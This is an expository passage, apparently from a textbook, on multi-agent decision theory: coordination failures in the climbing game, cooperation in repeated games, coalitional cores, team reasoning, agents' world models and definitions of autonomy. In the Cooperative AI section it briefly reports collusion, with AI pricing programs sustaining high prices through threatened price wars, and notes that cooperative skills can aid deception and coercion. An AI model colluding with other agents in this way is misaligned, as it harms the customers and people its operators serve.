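NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer could check a guessed solution in exponential time. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP contains problems outside P, so the last row does not depend on any conjecture. Researchers generally believe that NEXP is also larger than EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. If so, exponential time isn't enough to solve an NEXP-complete problem in the worst case.

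The proof uses a tiling problem that shows where the difficulty comes from. There is a huge square grid, with rules about which types of tile may lie next to each other. Each agent sees one of two randomly chosen squares and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if their answers break the rules, for example if both saw the same square but named different tiles. They can be sure of not losing only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole grid. A grid a million squares wide contains a trillion squares, although its width can be written in about 20 binary digits. The problem is hard even though the agents have no conflict of interest, because each answer has to fit whatever the other agent would say about any square it might have seen.

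This is a worst-case result, and some team problems are much easier. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites an early result of Radner's for one-off decisions in which all the random quantities are normally distributed and the costs are quadratic. These problems have optimal policies in which each member's decision is a linear function of what that member observes. But even one-off team problems are NP-hard in general.

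### The climbing game

Two agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate in a game with only nine outcomes. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, demonstrated this with what they called the climbing game. Agents A and B each choose one of three actions, and both receive the number in the cell:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
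| **A1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents begin without knowing these numbers. Each keeps an estimate of what its actions pay, updates the estimate after every round, and chooses the actions with the highest estimates more and more often. Early on, each agent's partner is choosing almost at random, so the estimates are close to simple averages. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked them out:

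| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 ≈ −6.3 | (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 ≈ −7.7 | (0 + 6 + 5)/3 ≈ 3.7 |
| Agent B | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 ≈ −6.3 | (−30 + 7 + 0 + 6 − 0)/3 ≈ −5.7 | (0 + 0 + 5)/3 ≈ 1.7 |

The best outcome requires both agents to choose action 1, but that action looks terrible to an agent whose partner rarely chooses it. Both agents therefore turn to action 3 and get 5 each. B then finds that action 2 yields 6 when A chooses action 3. Once B has switched, A finds that action 2 yields 7, and both agents keep choosing it.

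The outcome with a payoff of 7 is an equilibrium that is hard to leave. Suppose B chooses B1 with probability *q* and B2 otherwise. A's expected payoff is then 41*q* − 30 from A1 and 6 − 6*q* from A3, so A1 is A's best action only if *q* is above 36/47, or about 77%. B would have to try B1 most of the time, losing 30 whenever A stayed on A2.

Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that could observe each other's actions and learn the payoff of every combination. These agents didn't do much better, because even though they could learn that the best combination pays 11, each still chose the best reply to its partner's past actions. Some optimism helped in a related game with two best outcomes and a penalty when the agents aimed for different ones. The agents judged each action by the most it could pay, multiplied by the chance that the partner would choose the matching action, and reached a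 best outcome every time.

Lyu and colleagues ran the climbing game with newer learning methods that include a "critic", a part of the training program that estimates how good the agents' actions are. In some runs each agent had its own critic, and in others a central critic considered both agents' actions. Over 50 runs per method, both methods settled on A3 and B3, with a payoff of 5. A single controller that chose both actions always found the payoff of 11. The central critic could represent the whole payoff matrix, but each agent still adjusted its own policy using an average over the other's current behavior. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game to test whether learning algorithms can move beyond a merely decent outcome.

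Treating a common-payoff game as a single decision by a single agent gives the right value for the best outcome, but Garrido-Merchán explains that it leaves out how separate agents would each come to choose their part. If the agents in the climbing game knew the payoffs and could talk, "let's both choose 1" would be enough to coordinate them. The message would be believable because agents with a common goal have no reason to lie to each other, but they would still need a way to send it.

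### Cooperation between selfish agents

The two users in the network game can also settle on C without caring about each other. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ, and that both users follow a rule called grim trigger, under which they choose C until one of them chooses D, and then choose D forever.

While both follow the rule, each gets −1 per round. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so the expected total is −1/(1 − δ). A user who defects gets 0 now and −3 in every later round, for an expected total of −3δ/(1 − δ). Staying with C is at least as good when

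−1 ≥ −3δ, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

If δ is 1/2, staying with C gives −2 and defecting gives −3, so the user stays with C. If δ is 1/5, staying with C gives −1.25 and defecting gives −0.75, so the user defects. The threshold is δ = 1/3, which is surprisingly low, because a game with that δ lasts only a round and a half on average. The threat is also credible, because once both users are choosing D, neither gains by switching back to C alone.

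An altruistic user starts to choose C at a weight of 1/3, which matches the selfish user's threshold for δ only by coincidence. Defecting saves either user 1 ms. The selfish user weighs that against the 2 ms per round they will lose when cooperation ends, while the altruist weighs it against the 3 ms the other user loses now. The thresholds differ in Hashidate's example with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −2, where a selfish player needs δ to be at least 1/2 and an altruist facing a cooperator needs a weight of at least 1/3.

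Foresight makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because choosing D in every round is still an equilibrium for any value of δ. Under grim trigger, if a fault makes one C look like a D, both users will soon be waiting 3 ms per round for the rest of the game. Tit for tat, which copies the other user's last move, has the same threshold of 1/3 here, but a mistake does less damage because the users then take turns defecting and each waits 2 ms on average.

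A penalty can also produce cooperation. D beats C by exactly 1 ms whatever the other user does, so C becomes the dominant action if the network operator imposes a fine that is worse for defectors than 1 ms of delay. If the operator catches only one defection in ten, the fine must be worse than 10 ms of delay.

An observer who watches an ordinary round therefore can't tell whether a user chose C out of kindness, foresight or fear of a fine. To find out, the observer has to change the conditions:

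| User | Ordinary round | This round is the last | The fines stop | The other is sure to choose D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist with a weight of 1/2 | C | C | C | C |
| Selfish user with δ = 1/2, following grim trigger | C | D | C | D |
| Selfish user who faces a fine worth 2 ms | C | C | D | C |

A user who dislikes inequality and trusts the other user would choose C in the first three columns and D in the last. But these tests depend on what the users believe. A selfish user who suspects that the supposed last round is a test, and that later partners will hear about the result, has a good reason to choose C. Observers of real people or programs can seldom control all the conditions and beliefs that affect these choices, so a long record of cooperation is weak evidence about motives.

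### Incentives or motives

In the panel discussion that Binmore and colleagues published, Castelfranchi described two ways to encourage agents to serve a group. One is to use external incentives, such as prizes, punishments and taxes on pollution, which make it worthwhile for a selfish agent to help. The other is to give the agent pro-social motives, such as sympathy, altruism or a sense of group identity, so that it might be ready to make sacrifices. The agent could learn or inherit these motives, or a designer could build them in. Castelfranchi noted that human societies use both methods and wanted researchers to test which works better in which domain.

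Binmore answered the same question by remarking that a workable society can't rely on people being saints, and that only equilibria can survive in the long run as social contracts. Suppose each network user can install either a kind program, which puts a weight of 1/2 on the other user's delay and always chooses C, or a selfish program, which always chooses D. If the users care only about their own delay, they face the original matrix again, and both install the selfish program, even though two kind programs would have cooperated.

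This argument is strong when agents have different owners, but much weaker when one designer controls all of them, as with the firm's two radio machines, because nobody then gains by replacing a cooperative program with a selfish one.

Kindness can also survive between programs with different owners if it is conditional. Suppose a program can recognize the type of program it meets, and chooses C with its own type and D with a selfish one. Two such programs wait 1 ms each. If either owner switches to a selfish program, both wait 3 ms, so neither owner wants to switch. This arrangement meets Binmore's requirement that a social contract be an equilibrium, even though the programs may be cooperating because their designers made them care about each other.

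Incentives have weaknesses too. Somebody has to detect defections and collect the fines, and a selfish agent will behave well only where it can be fined.

### Cooperative games and the core

According to Shoham and Leyton-Brown, the basic unit in cooperative game theory, also called coalitional game theory, is the group, while in noncooperative game theory it is the individual. They warn that neither name implies that the players' interests agree or conflict.

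A coalitional game gives every group *S* of players a number *v*(*S*), the total that the group can secure by itself. In the simplest version, the members can share this total however they like. The theory assumes that groups can make binding agreements, and its subject is how the players will divide what they earn.

Suppose three delivery firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar, can save money by sharing vans. A firm that works alone saves nothing. Ash and Birch together save $80,000 a year, Ash and Cedar $60,000, and Birch and Cedar $30,000. All three together save $100,000. How should they split the $100,000?

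The core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving. All of the $100,000 must go to the three firms, and every group must get at least what it could secure by itself. An equal split fails this test, since Ash and Birch would get about $67,000 between them and could have $80,000 without Cedar. The conditions for the pairs limit what each firm can take:

- Ash and Birch need at least $80,000, so Cedar can get at most $20,000.
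- Ash and Cedar need at least $60,000, so Birch can get at most $40,000.
- Birch and Cedar need at least $30,000, so Ash can get at most $70,000.

A split of $50,000 for Ash, $35,000 for Birch and $15,000 for Cedar satisfies all three conditions, so it is in the core. Many other splits do too, and the firms may haggle over which to choose. Ash would like $70,000, and the others would like Ash to get less.

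The core can also be empty. Suppose three people divide $100 by majority vote, so that any two of them can take everything. If Ann and Ben agree on $50 each, Cal can offer Ben $60 and keep $40. Ann can then offer Cal $50, and every later agreement can be broken in the same way. For a division to be in the core, each pair would need at least $100 between them, so the totals for the three pairs would add up to at least $300. But each person belongs to two pairs, so those totals add up to only $200. This is a cooperative game in the technical sense, although every dollar for one person is a dollar less for the others.

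Like an equilibrium, an outcome in the core is one that nobody wants to leave, but the core also takes into account departures by groups. In the network game, a single user can guarantee a wait of no more than 3 ms by choosing D, and both users together can cut their total wait to 2 ms. If they can sign a contract and compensate each other, mutual C without any compensation is in the core. Mutual D is the only equilibrium when the game is played once, but it isn't in the core because the two users would leave it together.

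The theory does not explain how the players became able to sign contracts. The three firms can rely on courts, but two programs on a network may have no equivalent, and would then have to rely on repeated play and fines.

### Team reasoning

In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. Almost everybody thinks High is the obvious choice.

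Standard game theory has trouble explaining why. Both players choosing High is an equilibrium, but so is both choosing Low. If the other player chooses High with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 2*q* for High and 1 − *q* for Low, so High is better only when *q* is above 1/3. To estimate *q*, each player has to predict what the other will do, which depends on the other's prediction of them, and the definition of an equilibrium doesn't resolve this circularity.

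Altruism doesn't solve this problem either. If each player puts a weight of *w* on the other's payoff, every payoff grows by a factor of 1 + *w*, so the threshold for *q* is still 1/3.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden argued that people solve it by reasoning as members of a team. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", sees that the pair does best if both choose High, and does her part. In the network game, the same reasoning leads her to choose C, because mutual C gives the pair the shortest total wait. The payoffs stay the same, but the player looks for the best plan for the team instead of for herself.

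Bacharach thought people reason in this way when they see a situation as a problem for "us". Sugden put more weight on assurance, meaning that a person has good reason to do her part only if she is confident the others will do theirs.

Critics agree that people choose High but think individual reasoning is enough to explain it. A player with no idea what the other will do might set *q* at 1/2, which gives High an expected payoff of 1 and Low an expected payoff of 1/2. A player who expects the other to think like this also chooses High, as does a player who expects that, and so on. Defenders of team reasoning reply that this explanation has each player believing the other is thinking one step less than they are, and they can't both be right. The critics can answer that team reasoning also depends on *q* because of Sugden's need for assurance, since a team reasoner has to judge how likely the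 other is to reason as a team too.

Hi-Lo can't settle this because both sides predict the same choice. The climbing game would be a better test, if the players know the payoffs. A player who expects a random partner chooses action 3, which has the highest average payoff. If both do this, they get 5. If each instead chooses the best reply to a partner who plays action 3, A stays with A3, B moves to B2, and they get 6. With one more step, A moves to A2 and they get 7, and further steps change nothing. Step-by-step individual reasoning therefore follows the same path as Claus and Boutilier's learning agents and never reaches 11. Two team reasoners would go straight to 11, but only if they trusted each other a lot, because they risk getting −30.

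Team reasoning also cannot settle what to do when there is more than one best plan. Two drivers who ask "Which side should we drive on?" find that left and right are equally good, so they still need a convention or a signal.

### The Cooperative AI programme

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues set out a research programme called Cooperative AI. They defined a problem of cooperation broadly, as one in which agents look for ways to improve their joint welfare. The agents may be people, machines or organizations. They need not share a goal or care about each other, so the definition covers the robot football team, the selfish network users and the three delivery firms.

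The programme focuses mainly on the abilities agents need, which Dafoe and colleagues group under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding means predicting what others will do and what they want, which a player in Hi-Lo must do to estimate *q*. Communication would solve the climbing game for agents that know the payoffs. Rosenschein and Genesereth's binding promises provide commitment. Institutions include rules and the means to enforce them, such as the operator's fines.

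"Cooperative" here describes an agent's skills more than its character, since an agent can have all of these abilities and use them badly. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that progress on cooperation may also make agents better at deception and coercion, because understanding what others want is useful for all three.

Hammond and colleagues (2025) continued this work in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They divide failures between AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as in the climbing game. Conflict happens when agents with different goals miss a chance to cooperate, as in the network game. Collusion happens when agents cooperate in a way that other people have reason to stop. For example, two pricing programs might keep each other's prices high by threatening a price war.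 This is the same grim trigger strategy that the network users follow, but here it makes customers pay more.

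## The agent's own model of the world

Two agents with exactly the same goals can act differently if they have different information. Alice, who was choosing between the club, the cinema and a video at home, is a good example. The club was her best option when the chance of finding Bob there was 60%. Now let that chance be *q* and keep her utilities and Carol's habits as they were. The club is worth 112.5 to her on average if Bob is at the cinema and 11.25 if he is at the club. The cinema is worth 68.75 if he is at the club and 13.75 if he is at the cinema. Her expected utilities are therefore:

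- Club: 112.5 − 101.25*q*
- Cinema: 13.75 + 55*q*
- Home: 50

The club is best when *q* is below about 0.617, staying home is best from there to about 0.659, and the cinema is best above that. If three people with Alice's utilities put *q* at 0.60, 0.64 and 0.68, the first would go to the club, the second would stay home and the third would go to the cinema.

This is why an observer can't tell Alice's preferences from her choice alone. If she stays at home, she may have the utilities above and believe that *q* is 0.64, or she may believe that *q* is 0.60 and get 55 from a video instead of 50.

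*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as having a goal, a model of the world and a policy, and anyone who knows two of these can try to work out the third. Planning uses a goal and a model to find a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to look for the goal. The observer has only Alice's behaviour, and would also need to know either her goal or her model to work out the other.

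The observer can learn Alice's probability that Bob is at the club, *q*, by offering her more choices. Suppose she can choose between a bet that pays $10 if Bob is at the club and a lottery that pays $10 with a known probability λ. If the money is worth the same to her wherever Bob is, she will switch from the bet to the lottery when λ passes *q*, however much she likes videos. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an agent whose preferences over all possible acts satisfy a strict set of axioms behaves as if it had a single set of probabilities and a utility function. But inferring both in this way requires far more choices than anyone usually observes, and Richens and colleagues note that most current AI systems don't satisfy such axioms.

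### Updating a belief

Agents also change their beliefs as evidence comes in. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) illustrates this with the tiger game, a standard example. A contestant faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The contestant can also listen for a growl, which has a payoff of −1, but hears it from the correct side only 85% of the time.

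An agent updates its probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each possibility by the chance of the new evidence if that possibility is true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The contestant starts with 0.5 for each side. After a growl from the left, the products are 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 for the left and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for the right, which rescale to 0.85 and 0.15. A second growl from the left raises the probability of the left to about 0.97, while a growl from the right instead would bring it back to 0.5.

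If the tiger is on the left with probability *p*, opening the right door has an average payoff of 110*p* − 100. With one move left, listening is useless but loses only 1, so the contestant should open the door only if *p* is above 0.9. After one growl from the left, *p* is 0.85 and opening would average −6.5, so the contestant needs a second matching growl, which raises the average to about 6.7. A contestant with three moves could listen twice, then open a door if the growls match and listen again if they don't. This plan averages about 2.7, compared with −3 for listening every time.

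The contestant can forget the individual growls and keep only the current probability. Hearing growls from the left, then the right, then the left gives the same probability, 0.85, as hearing a single growl from the left, so the best choice is the same in both cases.

### Types and common priors

In the tiger game the unknown fact is where the tiger is, but in many games it is what the other player wants or knows. In the late 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed handling this by giving each player a type, which contains all the private information that matters for the player's decision, including its payoffs and beliefs. The types are drawn at random at the start, and each player learns only its own.

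Suppose some users of the network are selfish and the others are fair-minded, meaning averse to inequality with α = β = 1/2. Selfish users always choose D. Fair-minded users choose C only if they are at least 75% sure that the other user will. If each user is independently fair-minded with probability 0.8, there is an equilibrium in which all fair-minded users choose C. If the probability is 0.7, fair-minded users defect as well. Both users then wait 3 ms, even though 49% of pairs consist of two users who would have cooperated if they had known each other's type.

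Theorists usually add a common prior, meaning that all players agree on the probabilities with which chance draws the types. Players can still end up with different beliefs, because a player's own type may be evidence about the other's. Suppose the probabilities are:

| | User 2 fair-minded | User 2 selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 fair-minded** | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **User 1 selfish** | 0.1 | 0.2 |

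A fair-minded user thinks the other user is fair-minded with probability 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, while a selfish user thinks so with probability 0.1/0.3, or about 33%. Only 70% of users are fair-minded, as in the case where everybody defected, but fair-minded users can now cooperate because they tend to meet each other.

Aumann defended the common prior on the grounds that people with the same information have no reason to hold different beliefs. A theorist who could give every player a different prior could also explain almost any behaviour. But in 1976 Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior, and their estimates of some probability are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), then the estimates must be equal. Many economists find this consequence of the assumption hard to accept, and people do seem to agree to disagree all the time.

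Stephen Morris pointed out in 1995 that the usual axioms of rational choice don't require two people to start from the same prior. Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that nobody was ever without a type, so the moment before chance draws the types is a fiction, and it is unclear what beliefs at that moment would mean. The assumption of a common prior looks safest for two copies of one program, because their designer can give both the same prior, but it is much less safe for programs from rival firms.

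### Agents that model each other

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi instead describe a game from one agent's point of view. The agent has its own beliefs about the world and about the other agents, and the others may have started with different ones. Their model is called an interactive POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the one-agent version of the team problem in the previous section.

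Two contestants, Iris and Jack, now stand in front of the tiger's doors, each with the same payoffs as before. Whenever either of them opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, and all earlier growls become useless. The doors creak, so Iris can hear whether Jack has opened one, though she sometimes mishears. To know how far she can trust old growls, she needs to predict what Jack will do, which depends on what he believes.

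Iris therefore needs probabilities for combinations of two things, the tiger's position and Jack's state of mind. Suppose she knows that Jack starts at 0.5 and so will listen first. She listens too, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. Her beliefs are now:

| Tiger | Jack heard a growl from | Jack's probability for "left" | Iris's probability for this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
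| Left | Right | 0.15 | 0.1275 |
| Right | Left | 0.85 | 0.0225 |
| Right | Right | 0.15 | 0.1275 |

She can infer from one growl that there is an 85% chance the tiger is on the left and a 74.5% chance that Jack also leans towards the left. She can't directly observe or change his beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build both restrictions into their model as part of what makes agents autonomous.

A simpler approach is to treat Jack as noise, for example by assuming that each door has a fixed 10% chance of opening on every move. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared the two approaches in a three-move game in which Iris starts with no idea what Jack believes. If she has heard one growl and no creak by the second move, the probability that Jack is listening is 96.6% under the detailed model but still 80% under the noise model. The detailed model led to higher expected payoffs in two- and three-move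 games. It made no difference in a one-move game, because Iris had no chance to use what she learned.

So far Jack has modeled only the tiger. If he also models Iris, she needs a model of his model of her, and he may need a model of that. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi sort agents into levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about the world and about agents up to level 1, and so on. The step-by-step reasoners in the climbing game had similar levels.

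The nesting of models has to stop at some level, partly because of the computation it requires. If an agent considers *M* possible models at each level, then reasoning at level *l* means solving on the order of *M*^*l* planning problems. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand problems, each of which can be hard on its own.

Self-reference is a deeper obstacle that more computing power doesn't remove. Suppose both players in Matching Pennies are programs that predict each other's choice perfectly and then pick the best reply. Player 1 copies Player 2's choice, and Player 2 does the opposite of Player 1's. Whatever the two programs choose, one of them must have predicted wrongly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the general result to the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem).

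An agent that stops at a given level of reasoning about others can therefore lose to a more sophisticated one whose reasoning it can't represent. Equilibrium analysis avoids these levels, but it doesn't help an agent choose between several equilibria, or decide what to do when it expects others to depart from one. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduced the computation needed to update beliefs by tracking a random sample of possible situations and models instead of all of them. This doesn't reduce the number of plans an agent has to compare.

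### Robots without a model

Everything so far assumes that agents have a world model, an internal way to predict the results of their actions. The term is loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among the things it can refer to, and points out that a model only needs to capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

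The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that robots can do without a model of the world. He built robots out of layers, each of which connected sensors to motors almost directly. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No part of the robot held a map. A robot called Herbert collected empty drink cans from offices, and its hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. Herbert didn't need to represent the can because it could sense it directly.

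Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A stored map takes effort to build and goes out of date when someone moves a chair, while a fresh sensor reading is current. He also thought AI researchers had designed tidy formal models and assumed that cameras and other sensors would one day fill them in.

His approach works well when the robot can sense everything it needs at the moment it needs it. But in the tiger game, a contestant who reacts only to the latest growl can never be more than 85% sure, and so should never open a door. The contestant has to keep track of earlier growls, but can do this with a simple count instead of probabilities. Opening a door once one side is ahead by two growls produces the same actions as applying Bayes' rule and opening at 0.9. This counting rule could be said to have no model of the tiger, or to have an implicit one in its two-growl threshold.

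### Recovering a model from a policy

Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about hidden models of this kind. They assume a world with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent sees the state fully and doesn't randomize. It chooses its actions based on the goal it is given and what has happened so far. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth, *n*.

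They also assume that the agent is competent. For every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the failure rate. A world model, in their sense, is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

The proof works by asking the agent to choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7, and the door always closes again. We give the robot the goal of pushing ten times and seeing either at most *r* openings or more than *r*. Its first move, left or right, commits it to one of these. The chances of success are:

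| *r* | At most *r* openings | More than *r* openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than *r* |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than *r* |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most *r* |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most *r* |

A perfect agent switches at *r* = 7. We can observe this without knowing anything about the door, and the switch implies that a push works with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, the range would be about a tenth as wide. We can reconstruct the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

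A less competent agent reveals less. If δ is 0.5, the agent may make the worse choice whenever that choice is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. That is true at 6 and 7 but not at 5 or 8, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8.

In general, if the true probability is *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a true probability of 0.7, this gives:

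| Depth of goals | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Making the goals a hundred times longer cuts the maximum error to about a tenth. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If *P* is 0.01, the depth is 101 and δ is 0.5, the error can be as high as 0.02, twice the probability itself.

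The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals all concern the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even rough probabilities from such an agent's policy. For example, a robot that has to open the door on its next move needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It would push rather than kick if pushing worked 70% of the time and kicking 30%, and it would do the same if the figures were 2% and 1%.

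They also tested the method on trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Yet the average error was low, and it fell as the goals got deeper, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This is a strong argument against trying to build a flexible, far-sighted agent that doesn't have to learn how the world works. It applies less to Brooks, whose robots had a fixed set of jobs and dealt mostly with what was in front of them. His advice to engineers also largely holds, since they don't have to build the model in as a separate part.

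### What it means to contain a model

In the theorem, an agent "contains" a world model if the model can be derived from the agent's policy. A table that lists the right action for every goal and every history would contain a world model in this sense. Looking up an entry involves no prediction, but someone who read enough entries could work out how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense.

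The recovered model describes the real world, which may differ from what the agent believes. If Alice misjudges Bob's habits, she will fail at some goals, and the theorem may then give only a weak guarantee. For such cases, Richens and colleagues offer a second version of the theorem, which assumes that the agent does well by the standards of its own model and recovers that model instead. Savage's approach also recovers subjective beliefs, but it can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and needn't have learned anything.

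A world model that someone could extract in principle may be of little use in practice. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes current language-model agents as having only fragments of world models, spread across prompts, learned weights, tools and controlling code. This makes the fragments hard to inspect or correct.

### Random choices, hidden states and memory

Real agents often randomize and rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided that the failure rate is below 1/2. The limit matters for this method because an agent could toss a coin whenever it faced an either-or goal. The chances of the two branches add up to 1, so it would succeed half the time, which is always at least half as often as the best agent. It would therefore meet a failure rate of 1/2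 even though its choices revealed nothing about its environment.

Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough. We could ask the robot to aim for either one failed push or several successful pushes in a row. If the true probability of a successful push is 0.7, three successes in a row (34%) are more likely than one failure (30%), but four in a row (24%) are not. From the robot's choices in these two cases, we can infer that the probability is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

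The extension to hidden states holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes admits is odd. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent has to know the odds to choose the right branch. After that, it can move at random and may achieve its goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in such a world could be perfect without knowing anything about that world. The result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

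*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average over a set of tasks, and shows that what the agent must represent depends on what the tasks test. Suppose the tasks are simple bets on whether an event will happen. An agent that always bets correctly must know which events are more likely than not, but it would make the same bet at 60% as at 90%. To recover the actual probability, one has to let the agent choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with different known odds, as the observer did to measure Alice's *q*. Even a perfect model of this kind may include how often pushing and kicking open the door without settling whether a kick would have worked on the occasion when a push failed.

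Agents may also have to infer from experience which world they are in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents. For example, a delivery robot may be in either of two buildings, with an identical-looking junction on every good route. It should turn left in one building and right in the other, and a wrong turn costs 10 points. If the robot loses at most 1 point on average in each building, it can turn the wrong way at most 10% of the time, so it turns left at least 90% of the time in one building and at most 10% in the other. Since the junction looks the same, this difference must come from the robot's memory, which has to distinguish the buildings in at least 80% of cases. If the same turn were right in both, the robot could forget which building it was in.

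These theorems also assume that the world changes by fixed rules, which is a problem when the world includes other agents that learn. The chance that choosing D brings a network user no delay depends on the other user's policy, which may change in response. One way to restore fixed rules is to treat the other agent's memory and beliefs as part of the world's hidden state, much as Iris did with Jack's. But a full description would have to include the other agent's model of the first agent, which leads to the same endless nesting.

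## What autonomy means, and its degrees

For Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, autonomy partly means having beliefs that others can't reach directly. Other researchers use the word for acting without help, learning, or having goals of one's own. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe complain that people in the field use the word constantly but seldom define it precisely. Many assume that every agent is autonomous, which makes the adjective redundant.

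### Four definitions

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) say in *Intelligent Agents* that autonomous agents operate without direct intervention by humans or others and have some control over their own actions and internal state. In *Agent Software*, Jennings describes the same idea in degrees, saying that an agent should be able to do most of its problem solving without intervention and should have "a degree of control" over what it does.

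Russell and Norvig focus more on where an agent's behaviour comes from. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes them as saying that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. Luck and d'Inverno, in a shorter paper also called *Autonomy*, describe a similar distinction that the AI researcher Luc Steels drew between automatic and autonomous systems. An autonomous system has to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates, and by that standard most robots of the time were only automatic.

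In a third definition, from Luck and d'Inverno's *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995), an autonomous agent generates its own goals from motivations. A motivation such as greed doesn't specify a state of the world to bring about, but it can give rise to a goal that does, such as robbing a bank. Each motivation has a strength, which may be fixed or may vary (hunger grows until the agent eats). The agent chooses from a store of possible goals those that do most to satisfy its motivations. Something that serves a goal but has no motivations is still an agent, though not an autonomous one. A knife, for example, is an agent while somebody is cutting a steak with it. Autonomy has no degrees under this definition, because a system either generates its own goals or doesn't.

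Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, treats autonomy as a relation in which an agent is autonomous from somebody or something. He separates executive autonomy, which is an agent's freedom over how it pursues a goal, from motivational autonomy, which is its freedom over which goals it has. A motivationally autonomous agent can adopt another's goal, but only when this serves a goal it already has, which Castelfranchi calls "self-interested goal adoption".

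In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) defines goal adoption more exactly as coming to have a goal because you believe another agent has it. Adam Smith's butcher adopts the customer's goal of having dinner because he wants to be paid. Two people who need each other's help to reach a common goal adopt parts of each other's plans. Occasionally an agent adopts a goal purely for the other's sake. Self-interested adoption is therefore compatible with altruism, provided the other's good is already among the agent's own goals.

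### One shopping program, four verdicts

Suppose Dana gives a program $150 and a wish list with the most she would pay for each item: $60 for a kettle, $50 for a lamp and $80 for a backpack. The program watches online shops, decides what to buy and pays for it. Its utility is the total it saves compared with her limits. Today the kettle costs $45, the lamp $40 and the backpack $68, for a total of $153, which is $3 over the budget.

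One version of the program follows its designer's rule, which is to buy whichever affordable combination saves the most today. It buys the kettle and the backpack, saves $27, and has $37 left, which isn't enough for the lamp. A second version has tracked prices for a year and learned that backpacks usually fall to $58 the week after. It waits, then buys all three items for $143 and saves $47.

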